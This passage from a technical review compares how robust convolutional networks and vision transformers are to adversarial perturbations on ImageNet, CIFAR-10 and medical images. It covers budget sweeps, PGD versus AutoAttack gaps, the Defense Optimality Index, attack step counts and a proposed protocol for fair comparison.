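Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average and 20.5 points at worst. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), adversarial training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 66.1% for ResNet-50, from 83.8% to 77.1% for ConvNeXt-B and from 75.8% to 73.4% for ViT-B. The ViT's small loss is misleading because an ordinary ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone is a weak baseline;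 with 14 million extra training images, it reached 84.6%.

### A sweep from 1/255 to 5/255

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 29 CNNs and seven ViTs at a budget of 2/255. They used a version of adversarial training that needs less compute, which reuses each batch of images four times and updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. They then attacked every network with 20-step PGD on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives accuracy for four of the networks. ResNetRS101 is a CNN with an updated ResNet design.

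| Budget | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNetRS101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 60.59% | 68.31% | 72.35% | 68.59% |
| 1/255 | 45.33% | 52.46% | 54.65% | 54.26% |
| 2/255 | 31.49% | 36.44% | 36.62% | 40.01% |
| 3/255 | 20.56% | 23.17% | 22.21% | 28.13% |
| 4/255 | 13.21% | 13.74% | 12.55% | 18.97% |
| 5/255 | 8.15% | 7.79% | 6.74% | 12.70% |

ViT-B/16 starts 7.7 points ahead of ResNet-50. Its lead shrinks to 5.0 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 0.5 points at 4/255. At 5/255 it is 0.4 points behind, or about 180 of 50,000 images. ViT-L/16 starts 11.8 points ahead but is already behind at 4/255.

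Much of the transformers' lead was there before any attack. Attack success rates remove that head start:

| Budget | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNetRS101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 25.2% | 23.2% | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| 2/255 | 48.0% | 46.7% | 49.4% | 41.7% |
| 3/255 | 66.1% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| 4/255 | 78.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| 5/255 | 86.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% | 81.5% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are never more than about 2 points apart. The ViT does slightly better up to the training budget of 2/255 and slightly worse from 4/255. Linear interpolation gives half-success budgets of 2.11 grey levels for ResNet-50, 2.17 for ViT-B/16 and 2.03 for ViT-L/16. The 2.4-fold difference that Shao and colleagues' figures give for ordinary networks is absent here.

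ResNetRS101 is a better match for ViT-B/16, because their clean accuracies are within 0.3 points. ResNetRS101 is more accurate at every budget, by as much as 5.2 points, and its half-success budget is 2.48 grey levels. ResNet-50 is also more robust at all five budgets than ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches and has a similar clean accuracy of 59.25%.

Across all 36 networks, half-success budgets are close to the training budget, ranging from 1.9 to 2.6 grey levels for the CNNs and from 1.6 to 2.2 for the ViTs. The CNNs' small advantage may come from training, since Awad and colleagues trained the CNNs with SGD and stopped early, but trained the ViTs with Adam for 300 epochs. These training differences can't explain differences among the CNNs, though. ResNet-152 and ResNetRS101 are about the same size and had the same training settings, yet their accuracies at 2/255 were 33.0% and 40.0%.

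Awad and colleagues also ran MIG, the integrated-gradient attack, on 1,600 images. Under MIG the order of ResNet-50 and the two ViTs never reverses, and at 5/255 ViT-L/16 keeps 24.3% accuracy against the ResNet's 16.1%. But PGD reduced the same ViT-L/16 to 6.7%, so MIG missed many successful perturbations, and the PGD figures are a better guide to robustness.

Transferred attacks show a similar pattern. Awad and colleagues attacked robust networks using MIG at 16/255 with small, adversarially trained surrogates. With three CNN surrogates, seven robust CNNs kept an average accuracy of 9.0% and a robust ViT-B/16 kept 19.3%. With a ViT surrogate, the CNNs kept 23.8% and the ViT 6.9%. Splitting these gaps as in the earlier transfer calculation gives a match part of 13.6 points and a target part of −3.3, which slightly favours the CNNs. There was only one transformer target, but the robust networks'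 protection again came mostly from the surrogate being of the other kind.

### How far PGD overstates robustness

Awad and colleagues' white-box sweep used only PGD, which could overestimate robust accuracy by different amounts for different architectures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of 21 robust ImageNet networks at 4/255 under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack by 1.1 to 6.0 points for the nine CNNs (average 3.2) and by 1.6 to 3.5 points for the twelve transformers (average 2.6).

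The averages are close, but the error can still distort a comparison of two networks. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, both with convolutional stems, each have 73.4% clean accuracy on these images. The CNN leads by 3.3 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so a study that used only PGD would have reported a clear advantage for the CNN.

On CIFAR-10, PGD may instead overstate robustness more for ViTs than for CNNs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes a CNN whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.1% under 100-step PGD and 48.1% under AutoAttack, a fall of 3 points. For one of Jain and Dutta's adversarially trained ViTs, the fall was 6 points. So there is no standard correction for Awad and colleagues' results. The 0.4-point reversal between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 is far too small to trust. ResNetRS101's lead of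 about 5 points is more likely to be real, but it could shrink considerably under AutoAttack.

### The strongest networks on ImageNet

Liu, Dong and colleagues concluded from their benchmark, ARES-Bench, that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs. Their best network, a Swin Transformer, had over 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. They attributed this result to its combination of self-attention and stages of decreasing resolution, which they think lets training focus on global features.

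Reznik and colleagues' figures allow a comparison with the best CNNs. The last column is the attack success rate under AutoAttack at 4/255. MIMIR is another method for training robust networks.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ARES-Bench | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |
| Swin-L | MIMIR | 79.0% | 61.4% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | Singh and colleagues | 78.1% | 60.5% | 22.5% |
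| ConvNeXt-L | ARES-Bench | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 77.1% | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| ViT-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 76.8% | 56.0% | 27.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ARES-Bench | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ResNet-101 | ARES-Bench | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |

After adversarial training, the best Swin-L is 20 points more robust than ResNet-101. But the ResNet has less than a quarter as many parameters, and it had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation. ConvNeXt-L, which has the same size and also works in stages but has no self-attention, comes within about 2 points of Swin-L. That gap is roughly the sampling uncertainty for 1,000 images. Self-attention therefore adds little that a modern CNN lacks. The plain ViT-B, which has attention but no stages, does worse than ConvNeXt-B under Singh and colleagues' recipe.

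### Generated data on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and for years the most robust networks on it were WideResNets, which are ResNets with many more filters in each layer. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argued in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that ViTs had failed there because they overfit small datasets. They added 50 million images generated by a diffusion model and trained ViTs with TRADES. They used patches of 2 by 2 pixels because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32.

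After 1,000 epochs on the original images alone, ViT-B/2 had a robust accuracy of 56.9% under 40-step PGD at 8/255. Adding nine generated images for every original one raised this to 73.8%. The choice of optimizer also affected ViT-B/2's clean accuracy, which was 75.1% with SGD and 94.4% with Lion, a newer optimizer. Switching a WideResNet to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the CNNs were not at a meaningful disadvantage without it.

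The main results, under AutoAttack at 8/255, compare with the best WideResNets as follows:

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 24.4% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% | 23.8% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |

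The ViTs have higher robust accuracy than the WideResNets. ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters and beats a WideResNet with 267 million when both are trained on the same generated images for the same number of epochs. ViT-L/2 beats WideResNet-94-16 even though the WideResNet was trained on more and better generated images.

The attack success rates, however, differ by only 0.2 points between ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 and by 0.4 points between the two networks trained for 10,000 epochs, and both differences favour the CNN. The ViTs have higher robust accuracy because they classify more images correctly before any attack. That is an advantage for anyone choosing a network, but it doesn't mean that an attacker needs a larger budget.

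The amount of data may also explain why *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found CNNs ahead on its small datasets. According to the paper, attention-based networks might do better at sizes above those of its largest models, which have about 90 million parameters.

### Where the leaderboards stand

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, a transformer led on ImageNet and a CNN led on CIFAR-10:

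| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% |

Wu and colleagues' best ViT was only 0.3 points behind the CIFAR-10 leader, even though it did not use MeanSparse, a step applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the standings are weak evidence of what training methods from 2025 and 2026 could achieve with either architecture. RobustBench invites attacks designed for particular networks, and these could lower some of the scores.

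### How well architecture predicts the budget

A 2-point gap in robust accuracy corresponds to a small difference in budget. In Awad and colleagues' sweep, attack success rises almost linearly with budget until about half of the attacks succeed. If the two large ARES-Bench networks behave the same way, an attack on ConvNeXt-L reaches Swin-L's 21.8% success rate at about 3.7/255 instead of 4/255, so the attack on Swin-L needs a budget about 9% larger.

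Training can make a much larger difference to a single architecture. Reznik and colleagues list three robust versions of Swin-B, all with 88 million parameters. At 4/255, the weakest, from 2022, has a robust accuracy of 38.8% and an attack success rate of 48.5%. The strongest, trained with MIMIR in 2024, has a robust accuracy of 57.7% and an attack success rate of 25.6%. By the same straight-line estimate, an attacker needs nearly twice the budget against the strongest version as against the weakest. How a robust network was trained, and at what budget, therefore predicts the budget an attacker needs far better than whether it is a CNN or a transformer.

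## How to compare architectures across budgets

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 tested networks at only one perturbation budget. Testing at one budget is a poor way to compare a CNN with a vision transformer, because the budget affects how much their robustness differs and sometimes which one is more robust.

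### What goes wrong at a single budget

Two networks can only show a difference in robustness at budgets between two extremes. If the budget is smaller than almost every minimal perturbation, almost all attacks fail on both networks, and the results differ only in clean accuracy. If the budget is beyond saturation for both networks, their robust accuracy is zero, as it was for Bai and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 and DeiT-S at 4/255.

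Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget, even when both label every unperturbed point correctly. Risse and colleagues give an example in which half the points lie very close to the first classifier's decision boundary and half lie far away, while all the points lie at the same moderate distance from the second's. An attack with a small budget fools the first classifier on half the points and the second on none. With twice the budget, it still fools the first on half but fools the second on all of them. Testing at a few more budgets doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold at untested ones. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers, and data to test them on, such that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second.

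Reversals also happen with real networks. Risse and colleagues ran PGD on five small CNNs with the same architecture but different training. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each misclassified:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
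| Margin regularization for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Among the four networks trained for robustness, the one with plain adversarial training did best at 1/255 and narrowly worst at 8/255. If one of the others had been a transformer, studies at these two budgets could have drawn opposite conclusions about architecture.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found that the ranking of some of its 16 defended models reversed as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES model was more accurate under attack than a model with standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. This reversal matters little in practice because the larger budget, about 38 grey levels, damages an image badly. The paper still advises researchers to report whole curves of accuracy against budget as their main result.

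Carlini and colleagues gave the same advice that year, and added that the curve should continue until the attack succeeds on every image. This helps catch broken attacks. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a network still seems robust at that budget, the attack is broken.

Researchers can draw a whole curve without running a separate experiment for each budget. If the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image, sorting those perturbations by size gives the curve. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, researchers can run a binary search for each image, lowering the budget after a success and raising it after a failure. Eight rounds narrow a range of 8 grey levels to about 0.03 of a level.

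### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turn such curves into a ranking. They run a set of attacks on each network and record d(x; f), the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks finds for image x on network f. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as zero. For N test images, robust accuracy at a budget of ε is

$$R(\epsilon; f) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d(x; f) > \epsilon\}$$

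The area under this curve summarizes robustness over all budgets:

$$\mathrm{AUREC}(f) = \int_0^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} R(\epsilon; f)\, d\epsilon$$

To judge how large an area is, Scionis and colleagues compare it with that of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network in the pool. They call its curve the defense frontier. Its distances are

$$d_{\mathrm{def}}(x) = \max_f\, d(x; f)$$

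and ε_def is the budget at which its robust accuracy reaches zero. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the ratio of the two areas:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{AUREC}(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}_{\mathrm{def}}}$$

An image with a minimal perturbation of d counts towards robust accuracy at every budget below d, so it adds d/N to the area. The area is therefore the network's average minimal perturbation, and the DOI is that average divided by the frontier's. Suppose the minimal perturbations on three images are 1, 2 and 6 grey levels for network A, and 2 on each image for network B. The frontier's values are 2, 2 and 6, which sum to 10. A's values sum to 9 and B's to 6, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.6.

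The index depends on the pool, because adding a very robust network lowers every other network's score. But the ratio between two networks' scores doesn't change, since both have the same denominator.

Scionis and colleagues applied the method to 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per test. They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks and the other 13 to check them. For l-infinity perturbations, the chosen attacks traced the curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. At the standard budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The method's main benefit for l-infinity comparisons is therefore the full curve, rather than a much stronger attack.

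The table shows the six most robust ImageNet models under l-infinity attacks, labelled as in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Models I4, I9 and I10 come from Singh and colleagues.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Rank at 4/255 | DOI | Rank by DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 54.1% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |
| I9 | 54.0% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |
| I10 | 53.1% | 3 | 82.0% | 2 |
| I4 | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5% | 3 |
| I2 | 46.1% | 5 | 65.9% | 6 |
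| I1 | 45.3% | 6 | 74.1% | 5 |

At 4/255, I3 leads I9 by one image in 1,000, but averaged over all images, fooling I9 takes a perturbation about 12% larger than fooling I3 (83.9/75.0). I3 leads I1 by nearly 9 points at 4/255, but their indices differ by less than one point because I1's robust accuracy falls more slowly and overtakes I3's at a larger budget.

When Scionis and colleagues ranked models by AutoAttack at ten budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Under l-infinity attacks, however, they saw just one pair, I1 and I3, whose order changed only at budgets above 4/255. Much of the movement therefore probably happened at smaller budgets, where robust accuracy still depends heavily on clean accuracy. Ranking by attack success rate would remove that influence and might give a more stable order.

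The benchmark does not group its models by architecture, so the results don't show whether attacks need larger budgets against CNNs or against transformers. The attack pool also contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, so a network with misleading gradients could appear more robust than it is.

### What one area figure hides

Two networks can have the same area but very different attack success rates at a given budget. Suppose the first network has the ten minimal perturbations from the earlier success-curve example, which range from 0.2 to 6 grey levels and average 1.21, and the second has a minimal perturbation of 1.21 grey levels on all ten images. At a budget of 1 grey level, an ideal attack fools the first network on seven images and the second on none. At 1.5 grey levels, it fools the first on eight and the second on all ten. Nearly half of the first network's area comes from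 the one image with a minimal perturbation of 6 grey levels.

Scionis and colleagues accept that the area does not show whether a network is stronger against small or large perturbations, and suggest choosing between models based on the budgets that matter for the intended use. The area also increases with clean accuracy. If two networks have the same minimal perturbations on the images they classify correctly, but clean accuracies of 80% and 70%, the more accurate network has a 14% larger area.

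An l-infinity score does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Under l2 attacks, I1's index falls from 74.1% to 41.2%, while I2's rises from 65.9% to 78.2%.

For CNNs and transformers, it is more informative to compare the budgets that produce equal attack success rates. If a transformer needs twice the CNN's budget on every image, the ratio is 2 at every success rate, and the curves never cross. A ratio that changes with the success rate shows that the transformer's advantage differs between easy and hard images. Benz and colleagues' PGD results for ordinary networks and Awad and colleagues' for adversarially trained ones both include enough budgets to estimate this ratio for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 by linear interpolation:

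| Attack success rate | ViT budget ÷ CNN budget, ordinary training | ViT budget ÷ CNN budget, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.95 |

With ordinary training, an attack needs a clearly larger budget against the ViT than against the convolutional network at every success rate measured, so a half-success ratio of 1.5 summarizes the comparison fairly. With adversarial training, the ratio crosses 1, so which network looks more robust depends on the budget. Both sets of results come from PGD, and a stronger attack could change these ratios.

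### More attack steps are not a larger perturbation

"Budget" can also mean the amount of computation an attack may use. A larger perturbation budget allows bigger changes to the image, while a larger computing budget lets the attack search longer among changes of the same size. Dong and colleagues plot a separate curve for each type of budget.

The number of steps is rarely a realistic limit on an attacker. As Carlini and colleagues point out, almost anyone who can compute 100 steps of gradient descent can also compute 1,000. If extra steps raise the success rate, the shorter test overstated the network's robustness.

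Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how the number of PGD steps affects attack success on 42 pretrained networks. They froze each network, trained a new final layer on 100 ImageNet classes, and ran PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.16 grey levels. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 raised the success rate on ViT-B/16 from 39.9% to 91.6%. The same increase added only 2 percentage points on a small ViT trained with DINO, which learns from images without labels.

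The success rate after 10 steps gave no indication of which networks would fare worse with more steps (a rank correlation of −0.006). Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in the logit margin. They measure every change in the margin relative to the fall that a straight-line estimate predicts at the given budget. The margin left after k steps is then

$$m_k = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k$$

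Here λ is the original margin, κ is the predicted drop in margin minus the drop from a single step, and ρ_k (drift) is how much further the k-step attack lowers the margin than the single step does. The attack fails if m_k is positive.

Suppose the margin is 3 and the predicted fall is 2, so λ is 1.5. One step lowers the margin by 1.6, so κ is 0.2. Ten steps lower it by 2.6, so the drift is 0.5, m is 0.2, and the network still classifies the input correctly. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, the drift is 0.8, m is −0.1, and the attack succeeds. A large drift after ten steps is a warning sign because the attack has gained a lot by departing from its first direction and may gain more from a longer search.

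Across the 42 networks, the median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the extra success at 200 steps. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of networks, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.42 to 0.95. Measuring drift could still save a lot of computation, since the 200-step attack took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step attack took about 2. The longer attack raised the success rate by at least 20 points on 17 of the networks, including all 11 with the most drift. Of the 11 networks that looked most robust after 10 steps, only 5 were among those 17, about as many as in a random selection.

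An l-infinity test at 0.375/255 is relevant to the dispute over architecture because ordinary CNNs and ViTs differ at budgets in that range. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 raised the attack success rate by 27.7 points on ViT-B/16 and by 1.8 points on EfficientNet-B0, a CNN. Comparing these two networks with 10-step PGD would therefore overstate the ViT's advantage by about 26 points. However, the architecture does not seem to be the cause, because the extra steps added just 1.7 points on a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO. In the l2 test, going from 10 to 200 steps added 30.5 points on ConvNeXt-T, so this CNN was also far less robust than it first appeared.

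Huang and colleagues tested changes in the perturbation budget separately. Networks with more drift at one l2 budget tended to lose more of their surviving images at a larger one, but the average correlation was weaker, at 0.62. Drift can help identify which networks need a longer attack, but it can't replace measuring the success curve.

### A flat curve on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* shows that a study can cover many budgets and still not be able to rank architectures. It tested four CNNs and three transformers on four sets of medical images, with seven attacks and budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box success barely changed across these budgets, staying at 93% to 94% for the CNNs and nearly 100% for the transformers.

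The starting point of such a curve matters. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, distinguish two kinds. A robustness curve includes images that the network misclassifies without an attack, so at a budget of zero it equals the ordinary error rate. A margin curve counts the images whose label an attack can change, so it starts at zero. The medical study counts every misclassified image as a success, which makes its curves of the first kind. If A is clean accuracy and S(ε) is the success rate among initially correct images, the reported rate is approximately

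$$(1 - A) + A\,S(\epsilon)$$

For a network with low clean accuracy, this success rate is high at every budget. There is good reason to suspect low accuracy here, because the networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals, with no further training on medical images. The paper does not explain how their outputs correspond to the medical labels, and it reports neither clean accuracies nor a success rate at zero budget.

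Three of the datasets have 5, 7 and 9 possible labels. Random guessing would give error rates of 80%, 86% and 89% before any attack. If the study compared the 1,000 ImageNet outputs directly with the medical labels, the error rate could be close to 100%, and so could the reported success rate.

The CNNs still classified 21% to 24.5% of images correctly under attacks transferred from other CNNs. They presumably classified most of those images correctly before the attacks too, so these figures give only a rough minimum for their clean accuracy.

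The white-box curves would probably have been flat even with accurate networks, because attacks on ordinary networks saturate below 2/255. High initial error and early saturation both flatten the curve, and a flat curve doesn't show which architecture needs the larger budget.

The 6-point gap between the two kinds of network is also weak evidence. The white-box rate for CNNs was 79.6% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which one image can have several labels. Excluding that dataset raises the CNNs' average to about 98%. White-box attacks on ordinary CNNs should not fail on a fifth of images at these budgets, so either the attacks or the scoring probably worked poorly on CheXpert. The paper attributes the low transfer rate among CNNs on CheXpert to the dataset's multiple labels.

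Differences in clean accuracy can also produce a gap in transfer results when the success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the network got wrong before the attack. If two networks have clean accuracies of 10% and 40%, and a transferred attack fools each on half of the images it classified correctly, the reported success rates are 95% and 80%.

The study concludes from near-zero correlations that attack success is largely unrelated to perturbation size and image quality. But weak correlations are expected when the curves are flat, and budgets below one grey level might have shown a strong relationship. Classifying the unaltered images would have shown how much of the reported success came from the attacks, and would have required only one extra pass through each network.

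### A protocol for separating the explanations

A convincing comparison would vary architecture, training and attack separately. It could start with ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S, which are similar in size, and train each on the same images with several recipes, including one tuned for each network. It would also include versions of these networks that share an activation function, and transformers with and without a convolutional stem. Training each combination several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

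The main comparison should use images that all the networks classify correctly. If two networks each have 77% clean accuracy, both classify at least 54% of the test images correctly, or 27,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. These shared images are likely to be easier than average, so the comparison should also include each network's clean accuracy and its attack success curve on all the images it classifies correctly. With shared images, researchers can divide the ViT's minimal perturbation by the CNN's for each image and see whether the ratio is similar for easy and hard images.

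Ten tests could cover budgets from 0.05 to 25.6 grey levels, doubling the budget each time, with higher budgets added if any curve has not reached full success. That spacing is too coarse to detect a ratio of 1.1, so the steep part of each curve needs a search for minimal perturbations. From one grey level upwards, the test should also save each altered image as an 8-bit file and check whether it still fools the network.

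Every network should face the same broad set of attacks, plus any designed for its architecture. For transformers, that includes PGD with rescaled attention, with the resulting images tested on the original network. The result for each image is the smallest perturbation that any attack finds:

$$d(x) = \min_a\, d_a(x)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as fooled if any attack fools it. If two attacks each fool 60% of the images, together they may fool anything from 60% to 100%, so the higher of the two success rates can badly understate the danger. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to check that success no longer rises, and trying attacks that don't use gradients. If those succeed where gradient attacks fail, the gradients are probably misleading.

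Extra attack effort is most useful on the network that appears more robust, because a longer search can only lower the measured minimal perturbation. If the ViT seems to need a larger budget than the CNN, only a better attack on the ViT could remove the gap. Certified bounds would help further, because no future attack can overturn them.

Transfer attacks need their own curves, one for each surrogate. The surrogates should include an ordinary CNN, an ordinary transformer and a slightly robust CNN, and averages should exclude each surrogate's success against itself. For budgets large enough to make the perturbation visible, a second plot should show attack success as a function of PSNR and LPIPS.

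The white-box half-success budgets would then help to separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | What the test varies | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Features that the architecture tends to learn | Architecture, with the same recipe and attacks | The ViT needs a larger budget under every good recipe, and adding a convolutional stem reduces its lead |
| Training | Recipe, with the same architecture | Changing the recipe moves the half-success budget more than changing the architecture does |
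| Choice of attack | Attack, with the same trained networks | The ratio between the ViT's and CNN's budgets approaches 1 as the attacks improve |

Several explanations could be partly right, and their effects would multiply. For example, a measured ratio of 2.4 could come from a factor of 1.1 for architecture, 1.8 for training and 1.2 for a weaker search on the ViT. Steering a ViT towards fine detail, as proposed earlier, would then test whether learned features explain the architectural factor.

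Bai and colleagues' matched pair is a good starting point for comparing networks with ordinary training, but they tested it under AutoAttack at only two budgets, 0.001 and 4/255. Testing the same two networks at several budgets between 0.05 and 2 grey levels would show whether the transformer's small lead holds across that range, without any new training.
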